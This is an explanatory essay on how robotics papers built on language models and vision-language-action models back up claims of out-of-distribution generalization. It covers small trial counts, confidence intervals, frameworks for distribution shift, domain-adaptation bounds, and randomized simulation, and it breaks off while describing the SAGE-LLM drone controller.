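# How embodied language-model papers support claims of out-of-distribution generalization

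## Robots run by language models, and what their papers claim

An embodied language model is a language model, or a model built on one, whose outputs direct a robot, drone or vehicle. The robot may be a tabletop arm, a four-legged machine or a humanoid. Papers about these systems often claim out-of-distribution generalization, the ability to cope with objects, rooms, instructions or hazards that were not included in training. A household robot needs this ability because nobody can record training data in every kitchen where it will work. Anyone deciding whether to let such a robot near people therefore has to judge how good the evidence for the claim is.

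### Three ways to connect a language model to a robot

Suppose a robot is told to find a cup, wash it and put it on a shelf. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use a similar task as a running example in their survey of the field. A language model can be used in this task in three ways.

In the oldest arrangement, the language model only plans. It breaks the instruction into steps such as "go to the table" and "pick up the cup", and passes each step to a separate controller, which works out the joint movements. The language model learned from text and images, engineers designed the controller or trained it separately, and neither learned from the other's data. In a recent example from *LIVIN* (2026), a benchmark of simulated homes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra receives the instruction, pictures from the robot's head camera and readings of the robot's state, and commands a simulated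 humanoid through a whole-body controller.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs the robot's movements. The first model to carry the name was Google DeepMind's RT-2, described in *RT-2* by Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023). The team started from a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. They then wrote each robot action as a string of eight whole numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one to end the attempt. They divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin a token in the model's vocabulary. This let them train the model to answer questions such as "what action should the robot take to pick up the cup?" with a string of numbers. They drew these questions and answers from demonstrations that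 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen, and kept the original web data in the training mix.

In the newest arrangement, a general-purpose frontier model (one of the strongest chat models of the day) controls the robot through tools or a programming environment. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid through a small library of skills for navigating, picking, placing and opening drawers. The robot cleared away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer in a kitchen new to the system. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write code for a robot dog. The model finished five tasks, such as connecting to the dog's sensors and writing a program to detect a beach ball, in about 12 minutes on average, compared with 264 for a team of people using an older Claude model. It still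 could not steer the ball well enough to fetch it. Neither group trained its model further for the job, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general scaling rather than concerted work on robotics.

The line between a planner and a tool-using model is blurry, since *LIVIN* and *HomeBody* both place an OpenAI model above separate controllers. They differ mostly in how much of the system the language model builds for itself; in *HomeBody* it also constructs a simulated copy of the room. When judging a paper, it matters more that the results depend on the whole system, not just the language model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with several interfaces. When the models had to direct each movement of a simulated arm, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. When a VLA proposed the movements and the models could accept or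 change them, all of them did much better. A claim that a model can work in a new home therefore needs to specify what connects the model to the motors.

### The vocabulary, with a cup

A policy is the rule that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. In a VLA, the policy is the trained model itself. A trial, also called an "episode" or "rollout", is one attempt at the task, from the instruction to the cup on the shelf. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the task by the paper's own criterion. Gao and colleagues point out that successful motions do not establish that the washing is complete, so cleanliness needs a separate test. A paper that counts every cup that reaches the shelf will tend to report a higher success rate than one that also checks whether the cups are clean.

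Suppose the developers recorded their demonstrations in ten kitchens with thirty ceramic cups. Those situations, with their frequencies, are the reference distribution for the robot data. A test with one of the thirty cups in one of the ten kitchens, at a spot on the counter that the recordings skipped, is in-distribution because the scene is new but comes from the same range. A tin camping mug with a folding handle is out-of-distribution because it comes from a different range, and one can state the difference. This classification depends on which training data one counts, though, since a VLA's web images may well include camping mugs.

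Zero-shot means that the developers tested the system without further training on the test task or setting. The test can still closely resemble the training, as when a robot trained in ten kitchens is tested in an eleventh that looks almost the same. A zero-shot robot may also gather information about the setting before it starts a task. The *HomeBody* robot explored and mapped its unseen kitchen before anyone gave it a chore.

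### Where the hope came from

RT-2 is also the main source of the expectation that robots of this kind would generalize. Brohan and colleagues noted that the most capable vision-language models learn from billions of words and images, and that robot data seemed unlikely to reach that scale soon. But putting a cup on a shelf requires knowing what cups and shelves look like as well as how to move an arm, and the web has plenty of information about the former. A single model that learns both might recognize an object missing from the robot demonstrations and handle it with a movement it learned from them.

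In roughly 6,000 trials, RT-2 did about as well as its much smaller predecessor, RT-1, on more than 200 familiar tasks, but it succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 and the other leading baseline on more than 280 tasks with unseen objects, backgrounds or environments. It could push a can onto a picture of a heart or move an apple to the number 3, though the robot data had nothing about hearts or numbers. The familiar tasks, labeled "in-distribution", also varied the placement of objects, the time of day and the robot's position, so they did not exactly repeat the training scenes.

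Web data may not explain all of RT-2's advantage over RT-1, because RT-2 was also far larger, and size alone helped. Comparisons within RT-2 are more informative. A five-billion-parameter version trained from scratch, without the web-trained weights, performed very poorly, and robot training that kept web data in the mix led to better generalization than training on robot data alone. This is decent evidence that web data helped RT-2 generalize, but a household robot also needs new motions, and the web data gave RT-2 none. Its physical skills stayed within the range of the demonstrations. Such a robot may recognize a camping mug as a cup and still not know how to hold its folding handle.

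Developers have since added much more robot data to the training mixture. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of manipulation recorded without a particular robot body, then trained it further on data that included more than 7,200 hours of robot work in real homes. Meituan, a Chinese company, used 147 million vision-language samples and 15,060 hours of trajectories from 12 types of robot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026). Many newer VLAs also replace RT-2's number strings with an added module that outputs continuous movements.

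It is less clear than the 2023 results suggested how much web knowledge survives robot training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation*, judge that VLAs still generalize far less well than the large models whose weights they inherit. They suspect that a mismatch between robot trajectories and the earlier text and image data makes the model behave as if it had lost what it learned from that data. *APT* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the added movement module, which starts from random values and distorts the language representations when trained jointly with the rest of the model.

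*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the assumption that a robot policy benefits from the vision-language model it is built on. The researchers turned a range of vision-language models into vision-language-action models (VLAs) by the same method, adding less than 1% new parameters, and trained each on the same robot data. Starting from a pretrained model consistently beat starting from scratch, as in RT-2. But a model's general ability poorly predicted how well the resulting robot policy worked, and in some environments the older Kosmos-2 beat the stronger Qwen2.5-VL. The weakness was more in vision than in language. All the experiments were in simulation, which limits how far the results apply to real kitchens.

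In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), changing only the weights of the underlying vision-language model raised scores by 7.6 to 21.4 points. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the better weights came from extra pretraining aimed at robot control. The choice of underlying model therefore matters, but a high score on picture questions is a poor basis for choosing one. That a robot is "built on a powerful vision-language model" is a reason to test whether it generalizes, but cannot replace the test.

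### How much ten trials can establish

Suppose the robot puts the cup away in 8 trials out of 10. Its observed success rate is 80%, but a robot with a long-run rate of 60% could easily do that well in ten trials. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. More exactly, if many teams each ran ten independent trials with the same robot and computed the interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain its long-run rate.

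The textbook formula takes the observed rate p and the number of trials n and gives p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 0.80 ± 0.25, or 55% to 105%, and a success rate above 100% is impossible. The formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. Wilson's interval behaves better. With z = 1.96 it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%. The robot may fail with about half the cups or with only one in seventeen. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Even 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

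Samples of this size are normal. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers that followed the field's standard practice and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. *NoTVLA* (2025) omits the intervals to keep its tables compact, and treats its 20-trial results on real robots as sanity checks, not as primary evidence of broad generalization. Trials are easier to run in simulation, but *RoboLab* (2026) also ran ten per task. It therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from single tasks, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about any one task.

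The interval covers only the kind of variation that the trials sampled, so adding trials does not fix every problem. For example, 100 trials with five unseen cups, 20 per cup, are plenty to support a claim about those five cups. For a claim about unseen cups in general, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that the relevant number is the number of objects, which is five in this example. The same reasoning applies to homes, since a thousand trials in one unfamiliar kitchen still sample only one kitchen.

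### The claim as it usually appears

*RT-2* set the pattern by claiming "significantly improved generalization to novel objects" in its abstract. Later claims are bolder, especially outside academic papers. Brett Adcock (2026), who runs the humanoid maker Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) goes further, claiming that the company's model can also operate unfamiliar types of robot in new places and on tasks for which it had no demonstrations. For drones and vehicles, the corresponding claim is about obstacles or layouts absent from training.

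These are all claims that something is new, but few specify what it is being compared with. A new home is very different from the training data of a robot whose demonstrations all come from one office kitchen. The difference is much smaller for a model like Xiaomi's, which was trained on thousands of hours of data from real homes that may include similar ones. The second robot may well be more useful, but its success in a new home is weaker evidence that it can handle something unfamiliar, such as a pan on fire or a toddler under the table.

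Some papers test generalization in randomized simulated scenes, with new layouts and obstacles in each trial. Benchmarks change a familiar task, for instance by moving the camera or rewording the instruction. Other studies test real robots on held-out objects, instructions or whole tasks, usually alongside baselines and ablations meant to show where the ability comes from. A few teams take their robots into unfamiliar homes or let independent evaluators run the trials, and some safety studies expose the system to hazards that are new to it.

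## What would count as a real distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in testing or use. By this definition, nearly every test involves one. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, counts a test as out-of-distribution whenever the distribution over observations, task contexts, physics or rewards differs from the training distribution. Testing a robot where 26% of the rooms are cluttered would qualify if 25% were cluttered in training. To judge a claim of generalization, readers need to know what kind of shift the test contained and whether a robot that had learned very little could still have passed.

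### A scenario as a draw of variables

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a useful framework for describing distribution shift. The survey covers policies that learn by trial and error from rewards, whereas many VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations. The framework applies to both because it describes the situations a policy faces.

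They use the word context, written c, for everything that distinguishes one trial from another and stays fixed during it. For a household robot, c might list the layout of the room, the objects, the instruction, the physics (such as how slippery the floor is) and how other agents behave. A scenario generator is the program or procedure that draws these values, and p(c) is the probability that it draws a given combination. The generalization gap is then

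gap = average success over training contexts − average success over test contexts.

A gap of zero means little by itself, since a robot that never moves scores zero in both places.

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a living room, and two pieces of furniture with a gap between them are in its way. The robot needs 0.86 m to pass safely. If the gap is narrower, it should take a longer route around the furniture. That route is always open. The training generator draws the gap's width uniformly between 0.80 and 1.60 m. One robot, the measuring robot, has learned the correct rule, while another, the width-blind robot, drives through every gap. Both are otherwise perfect.

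| Test | What the robots meet | Width-blind robot | Measuring robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | Same generator as in training | 92.5% | 100% |
| Changed frequencies | Same range, but 80% of gaps are under 1 m instead of 25% | 76% | 100% |
| Values outside the range | Gaps of 0.60 to 0.80 m | 0% | 100% |
| Changed relation | Same gaps as in training, but the robot carries a basket and needs 1.16 m | 55% | 62.5% |

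With fresh draws, only 7.5% of gaps are too narrow, so the width-blind robot looks competent. It would have a 46% chance of completing ten trials without failure. Kirk and colleagues conclude that when a policy trains on everything a generator can produce except a few held-out random seeds, testing on those seeds shows little more than that the policy didn't memorize its training environments. They still recommend this test as the minimum, because a lot of earlier work tested policies on the same environment used for training. The test is more demanding if training covers only a small sample. In the video-game benchmark Procgen, a policy trains on 200 levels, few enough to memorize, and is then tested on the full range of levels.

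The width-blind robot's score falls to 76% when the frequencies of gap widths change, although none of the gaps is of a new kind. Its developers could have predicted this without another trial. The robot succeeds in 70% of gaps under 1 m, which now make up 80% of the total, and in all wider ones, so its expected score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, set out the two assumptions behind such a calculation. The first, covariate shift, is that the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same. The second, overlap, is that everything that can occur in the new setting could also have occurred in the old one. Statistical tests on the inputs alone cannot verify the covariate-shift assumption.

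Values outside the trained range violate overlap. Trials with gaps of 0.80 m or more can't show what the robot will do at 0.70 m, however many are run. At 0.70 m, the two robots differ by 100 points, whereas they had differed by 7.5 before. But a value outside the range isn't necessarily difficult. A 3 m gap is also outside the range, and both robots would drive straight through it.

Test conditions can also fall outside the training distribution when each value appeared in training but the combination did not. Kirk and colleagues describe a policy trained with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Its training never combines friction of 0.5 with gravity of 0.5. They call success on such a combination combinatorial interpolation, and they expect it to be easier than extrapolation to values outside the range. They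 rank new values of a variable with no natural order, such as new types of object, as the hardest case. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle entirely unseen values unless the method incorporates prior knowledge. Pretraining on web data is one source of such knowledge.

A change in the relation between the input and the correct action violates the covariate-shift assumption. The basket sticks out by 15 cm on each side. The gaps look the same as before, but the correct action has reversed for widths between 0.86 and 1.16 m. The measuring robot now fails in 37.5% of trials because it still applies the old rule. The test is fair only if the robot has information about the basket, for instance from a camera or the instruction. Otherwise no policy could do well both with and without the basket.

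### Changes in appearance, instruction and action

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a familiar task. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, classify perturbations by what they do to a policy's inputs and required outputs. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen (pronounced "star-gen"), starts from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and has three labels:

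- **Visual:** the distribution of the initial camera images changes, as when the plate has a new color.
- **Semantic:** the instruction changes, as when "carrot" becomes "the orange object".
- **Behavioral:** an expert policy, meaning one that succeeds at the task, would change its distribution of actions. The carrot might be heavier than it looks.

The taxonomy labels a perturbation as visual, semantic, behavioral, or any combination of these. This gives seven possible sets of labels, which the taxonomy divides into 22 finer axes. Moving the carrot is visual and behavioral. Changing the instruction to "put carrot in sink" is semantic and behavioral. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini and naming the zucchini in the instruction is visual, semantic, and behavioral.

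A change that alters the correct action is a stronger test than one that alters only appearance. A robot that ignores its camera and replays one recorded arm movement will put a carrot on a blue, red or striped plate, and score 100% on a test of visual generalization. But it will miss the carrot if the carrot is moved by 10 cm. To pass this second test, a policy has to detect the change and produce a different movement. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* describes a similar difficulty with objects that seem related to the training data but need a different action strategy, like the camping mug with a folding handle.

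Tests of appearance are still worth running, because a robot that fails when someone changes the tablecloth is useless in most homes, but they are easier to pass for the wrong reason. The line between visual and behavioral changes is also blurry. ★-Gen classes a moved camera as visual because the arm should move exactly as before. But for a policy that works from images, the same patch of the image now corresponds to a different spot on the table, so the mapping from image to correct action has changed. In the robot trials run with the taxonomy, policies generally did better on visual changes than on behavioral ones, and camera viewpoint was the exception.

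★-Gen labels describe how a test task differs from a base task, which may not be how it differs from the training data. For example, moving a carrot is a behavioral perturbation of one scene, but the robot may have trained with carrots all over the table. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, therefore compare each test task with the training demonstrations. They object that the word "unseen" covers everything from a new countertop color to a new kitchen layout. In their scheme, a task is in-distribution if some demonstration matches both its initial view and its correct action sequence. It requires visual generalization if some demonstration matches the actions but none matches both, and behavioral generalization if no demonstration matches the actions.

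The RADAR tool retrieves the most similar demonstrations and uses a vision-language model to compare them with the test. Its labels were correct 92.5% of the time for one family of tasks, though it was less accurate where the visual differences were subtle. This scheme is stricter than the one based on generators. A new sample from the same generator can count as behavioral generalization if it puts the carrot where no demonstration had it. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a paper needs to specify which one it uses.

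### Why a theoretical guarantee rarely helps

Ideally, a developer would measure how different a new home is and calculate the worst failure rate to expect there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee of this kind for yes-or-no classifiers. Let S be the training setting, T the new one, and h a classifier from some family H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

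error in T ≤ error in S + ½D + 4 × √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ.

We can treat the living-room robot as a classifier that decides whether to drive through a gap by comparing the gap's width with a threshold. The width-blind robot's threshold is so low that it always decides to drive through. In the home in this example, 80% of gaps are under 1 m.

- The error in S is the robot's failure rate in training, 0.075.
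- D measures how far apart the two settings are, as far as this family of classifiers can tell. For any two classifiers in H, find how often they disagree in each setting. D is twice the largest difference. Two thresholds disagree about the gaps that fall between them, and the range from 0.80 to 1.00 m holds 25% of gaps in training and 80% in the new home. So ½D = 0.55.
- The square-root term allows for estimating D from samples, with m unlabeled measurements from each setting. The number v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is, and equals 1 for a single threshold. With a million measurements and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.02.
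- λ is the lowest combined error, in S plus in T, that any one classifier in H can achieve. Here a threshold of 0.86 m is right in both settings, so λ = 0.

The sum is 0.65, so the failure rate can be at most 65%. The robot actually fails in 24% of trials, so this bound is correct but useless. With gaps of 0.60 to 0.80 m, the two settings do not overlap, so ½D reaches 1 and the bound exceeds 100%.

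The basket is more troubling. The gaps are the same as in training, so D = 0 and only λ reflects the change. Any threshold between 0.86 and 1.16 m is wrong for some gaps in one setting or the other, and the errors add up to at least 0.375. The bound is then 0.47, close to the true failure rate of 45%. But estimating λ requires the right answers in the new setting, which the developer hoped to do without. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labeled data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. They ignored λ in their experiments on product reviews, where it was small. A developer who ignored it for the basket would calculate a maximum failure rate of 10% for a robot that fails in 45% of trials.

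Training the model's internal features to look alike in both settings cannot eliminate λ either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower bound on λ for any method that does this.

Realistic classifiers also make the sampling term very large. Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers with 1,600 inputs, which have a VC dimension v of 1,601. With 10,000 unlabeled examples from each setting, the term is about 7, while an error rate of 1 already means failing every time. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million examples from each setting. Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions, so they would need even more.

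Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 papers with bounds of this general type and found none that had computed its whole bound. They then calculated four bounds for networks that classified digits and X-rays, under favorable assumptions that included overlap. All four were above 1, too high to be informative. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to construct a better starting point for the calculation. But a robot makes hundreds of linked decisions in a trial, and one mistake changes what it sees afterwards. Bounds for single, independent judgments do not cover that. The theory does give a reason to distrust similarity as evidence, since a new home can look just like the training homes and still require different actions.

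### New compared with which data?

A camping mug may be missing from a VLA's robot data but common in its web data. Many VLAs also have a third, smaller training set for fine-tuning, so "new" could also mean missing from that set.

*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports a typical test, in which a two-armed robot was told to approach sunglasses, a plush doll and a toy duck. The paper describes these categories as entirely absent from pretraining, but it also credits the robot's success to the language and images in the model's general-purpose pretraining data. Both statements can be true only if "pretraining" in the first means the robot data. In that case, the test shows that the model can connect what it learned about ducks from images to a movement of the arm. That is a real achievement, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle objects absent from all its training data.

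Outside researchers sometimes cannot check whether a model saw an object in pretraining. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to test π0, a widely used VLA, on new objects in simulation, but could not audit its proprietary pretraining data. Instead, they called an object out-of-distribution if it was missing from the public fine-tuning dataset. They defend the choice on practical grounds, since someone deploying a robot mostly wants to know whether it can handle objects beyond their own demonstrations without having to collect more.

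Their results show why one label is not enough. When both the object to move and the place to put it were new, the fine-tuned π0 brought its gripper close to the right object in 84.7% of trials but completed the task in only 21.5%. On the original tasks, the figures were 99.0% and 47.6%. Performance fell much less on recognizing the object, which web data helps with, than on handling it. But a version trained without the proprietary robot data did better on the new pairs than on the original tasks, at 75.7% against 68.1%, so being new to the fine-tuning data evidently does not in itself make an object difficult.

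Research on image recognition suggests that a model can seem to generalize when its training data already contained similar examples. CLIP, a model trained to match web images with captions, became known for recognizing objects in sketches and paintings, which earlier models trained on photographs did badly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that such renditions made up at least 7.9% of a CLIP training set, or about 16 million images. When they trained CLIP again on 57 million natural images only, its performance on renditions fell markedly, which indicates that much of its apparent generalization to new styles came from having seen those styles in training.

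Copies of the test images in the training data do not explain this. The earlier paper *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test images, and scores dropped only marginally. The two findings are consistent because removing near-duplicates of one sketch leaves millions of other sketches in the training set. In robotics, the analogous mistake would be to check that no training image shows a particular camping mug and then conclude that camping mugs are new to the model.

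The right reference distribution depends on the claim. Robot data is a fair reference for the claim that web knowledge carries over into action, but the claim that a robot can handle what nobody foresaw has to be judged against all the training data. *Generalist Robot Manipulation beyond Action Labeled Data* (2025) shows that a paper can report results against both references. Its model learned partly from data without recorded robot actions, and the paper distinguishes between tasks missing from all the training data and tasks missing only from the action data.

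### Is everything an extrapolation?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) raises an objection to the whole idea of a trained range. It defines interpolation by the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For a single variable such as gap width, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest. For two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

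In high dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" cites a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in n dimensions, about 2^(n/2)/n training points are needed before a new point is likely to fall inside. For n = 100 that is about 11 trillion, and an image in the paper's ImageNet experiments has 150,528 dimensions. Replacing pixels with a trained network's internal features helped only when there were few features. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull, but with 30 only 1% did. If every camera image is an extrapolation, then "outside the trained range" applies to the easiest test as well as the hardest.

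The mathematics is sound, but it describes where a point lies relative to a finite sample, whereas "in-distribution" describes the process that produced the point. A new draw from the training generator is in-distribution even if its image lies outside the convex hull of the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that data of high intrinsic dimension requires extrapolation in the hull sense even when training and test data come from the same distribution. The hull of raw images therefore cannot show whether the distribution has shifted, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that it is a poor indicator of generalization.

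Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, challenges the claim about internal features. He compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to between 4 and 8 dimensions, which was enough to preserve their accuracy, and found that most test images then lay inside the training data's hull. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They showed that even a one-dimensional curve needs exponentially more data if it bends through many dimensions, and warned that methods for reducing dimensions can make points look like interpolations when they are not. The disagreement is therefore partly about which space to measure in. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than hull membership. His networks only classified digits and small photographs, so his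 results are suggestive at best for robots.

The distance between the test data and the training data matters. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, but not very far outside.

For robots, the practical answer is to define the range over a few named variables, such as gap width or the weight of a mug, rather than over pixels. This only partly meets the objection, because someone still has to choose the variables, and with enough to choose from, they could describe any test as new.

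### A short test for a genuine shift

Five conditions deal with most of these problems.

1. **The paper states its reference distribution.** It should say which training data the test is new to, and in what respect. Some recent benchmarks build this in. For instance, *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics* (2026) trains policies on a red bell pepper and tests them on a green one, and *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* asks for stated distributional assumptions in place of intuition.
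2. **The test changes a variable that matters to the task.** The best evidence comes from changes that alter the correct action.
3. **The task is still solvable** with the robot's own sensors and body. An unannounced basket that no camera can see would violate this.
4. **A simple policy fails.** If replaying a recorded movement or driving through every gap succeeds, the test cannot show that the robot learned more than that. Gaps of 3 m do not meet this condition, and gaps of 0.70 m do.
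5. **Nobody used the test in tuning.** This includes choosing between versions of the model or rewording its prompt after seeing test results.

The second condition is contestable because relevance depends on the robot as well as the task. The color of a plate should not matter, but a new color is a serious shift for a policy that has come to rely on it. A developer could reasonably include appearance changes and report them separately.

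Solvability is hard to judge when a task involves a hazard. If a pan is on fire, the cooking task may be impossible, and the right response is to stop or call someone. The solvability condition can then hold only if the success criterion credits that response.

People will also disagree about what counts as a simple policy. The robot that ignores width is an obvious choice in a one-variable example, but in a real kitchen a critic who has seen the test can usually devise some shortcut that passes it. It is more reasonable to require only that a few shortcuts named in advance fail. A test that simple policies pass may still matter to a buyer if the homes are that easy, because it measures performance there, but it doesn't show generalization.

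The requirements to state the reference distribution and keep the test out of tuning are hard to dispute in principle, but it is often difficult to verify that a paper has met them. Outsiders cannot inspect proprietary training data, and once a benchmark is public, its scenes and instructions may end up in the web data used to train the next model. For a closed model, a paper may be able to claim honestly only that a test was new relative to the data its authors could see.

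## Simulated scenarios with new layouts and obstacles

A simulator can rearrange a room, add obstacles and start another trial within seconds, much faster than a team can with a real robot. Many papers therefore cite success in randomized scenes as part of their evidence for generalization. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on which scenes the policy was trained on and which part of the system handled the new ones.

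### What training on few layouts does

Domain randomization means training a policy on many randomly varied versions of a scene so that it does not depend on any one of them. It became popular as a way to transfer policies from simulation to reality. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate blocks on a table from one camera image, using only crude simulated pictures. For each picture, they randomized the lighting and the textures of the table, floor and robot, moved the camera slightly and added up to ten distracting objects. The textures were plain colors, gradients and checkerboards, which few real tables have. They hoped that with enough variety in training, a real photograph would be just another variation. On 480 photographs of real blocks, the average error was about 1.5 cm.

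This test involved a distribution shift, since none of the photographs came from the renderer. The transfer was imperfect, with a larger error on the photographs than the 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Randomization also helps only with the variables that are varied, and Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height in the simulator, so training did not prepare the network for a higher table.

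Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many layouts a policy needs. They built CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to a coin. A program generates each level from a number called a seed. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, gave them all the same total amount of practice, and tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. The results for the larger of their two main networks were:

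| Levels in training | Solved, training levels | Solved, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The agent trained on 100 levels does slightly better than the others on familiar levels, but it fails a third of the time on new ones, even though the generator could have produced everything in them during training. The number of layouts needed also depends on the task. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of the familiar mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap didn't close until the training set reached around 128,000 mazes.

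Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, restarting at the first level on each new attempt. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

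These agents started from random weights, whereas a VLA starts from a model trained on a vast number of images, so 10,000 is not an estimate of how many kitchens a household robot needs. But the basic problem persists in recent robot work. *EmbodiedSmith* (2026) compared 20 hours of simulated demonstrations with fixed layouts to another 20 hours in which half the demonstrations had varied tabletop layouts. Policies trained on the mixed set did substantially better in randomized scenes. The researchers suspect that policies trained on fixed layouts learn to associate particular images with particular movements.

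### When a random scene is a new one

The randomized test in *EmbodiedSmith* was a real distribution shift for the policy trained on fixed layouts. For the policy trained on the mixed set, it was closer to a new sample from its training distribution, which already included randomized layouts. The comparison is good evidence that varied training helps, but weak evidence that either policy can handle a scene the randomization would never produce.

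*LabVLA* (2026), a paper on a VLA for scientific laboratories, credits its out-of-distribution results to randomized training scenes. The scene generator varies the room shape, benches, floors, lighting, instruments, posters and safety signs. Many of these changes affect only appearance, so a policy can succeed without adjusting its movements. Showing that the variety caused the generalization requires a comparison with a policy trained on the same amount of data but fewer layouts, as in *EmbodiedSmith*.

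Other recent studies separate the training scenes from the test scenes more carefully. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of an open VLA, on 100 simulated demonstrations per task under various kinds of randomization. It then tests the policies on unseen textures, distracting objects, table heights, camera positions and lighting, changing one factor at a time, and also tests them on real robots. A changed table height is a harder test than a new texture because the arm has to move differently. Changing one factor at a time shows which shift a policy fails on, but it doesn't test combinations.

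*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) trained a VLA in scenes built by a generative model and tested it in three tabletop scenes designed by hand for an existing benchmark. It also tested the VLA in scenes built from scanned household objects, with instructions such as moving a hammer to a white tray. This is stronger evidence than a test on scenes from the same generator with a new random seed, because a policy that has only learned the regularities of one generator should do badly in scenes from another source.

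### How SAGE-LLM controls a drone

SAGE-LLM, which appeared in February 2026, is a language-model controller for drones. Its developers claim both safety and zero-shot generalization. The task is a simulated chase in which a drone has to get another drone in its sights while avoiding large obstacles in the air.

A language model plans the chase by choosing high-level maneuvers. A retrieval system supplies it with knowledge about pursuit and flying, a safety filter checks its choices, and a separately trained low-level controller turns the approved maneuver into flight commands. The developers call the system "train-free" because they don't train the language model for the task or update it in new scenes.

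The knowledge sits in a graph with several layers, running from general situations to specific advice. The search moves down through the layers and looks for a connected path of entries that maximizes

Σ log(Φ + ε),

where Φ is an entry's relevance to the current situation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Adding logarithms ranks paths in the same way as multiplying the scores, so one irrelevant entry can sink an otherwise good path. Three entries with relevance 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to 0.081, which loses to 0.125 for three entries at 0.5.

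The filter builds on a control barrier function, a standard tool for keeping a machine out of a forbidden region. SAGE-LLM's "fuzzy" version adapts it to maneuvers that a language model describes in words, but the geometry is simple and uses each obstacle's center and radius. In the textbook form for a sphere, d is the drone's distance from the center, r is the radius plus a safety margin, and

h = d² − r².

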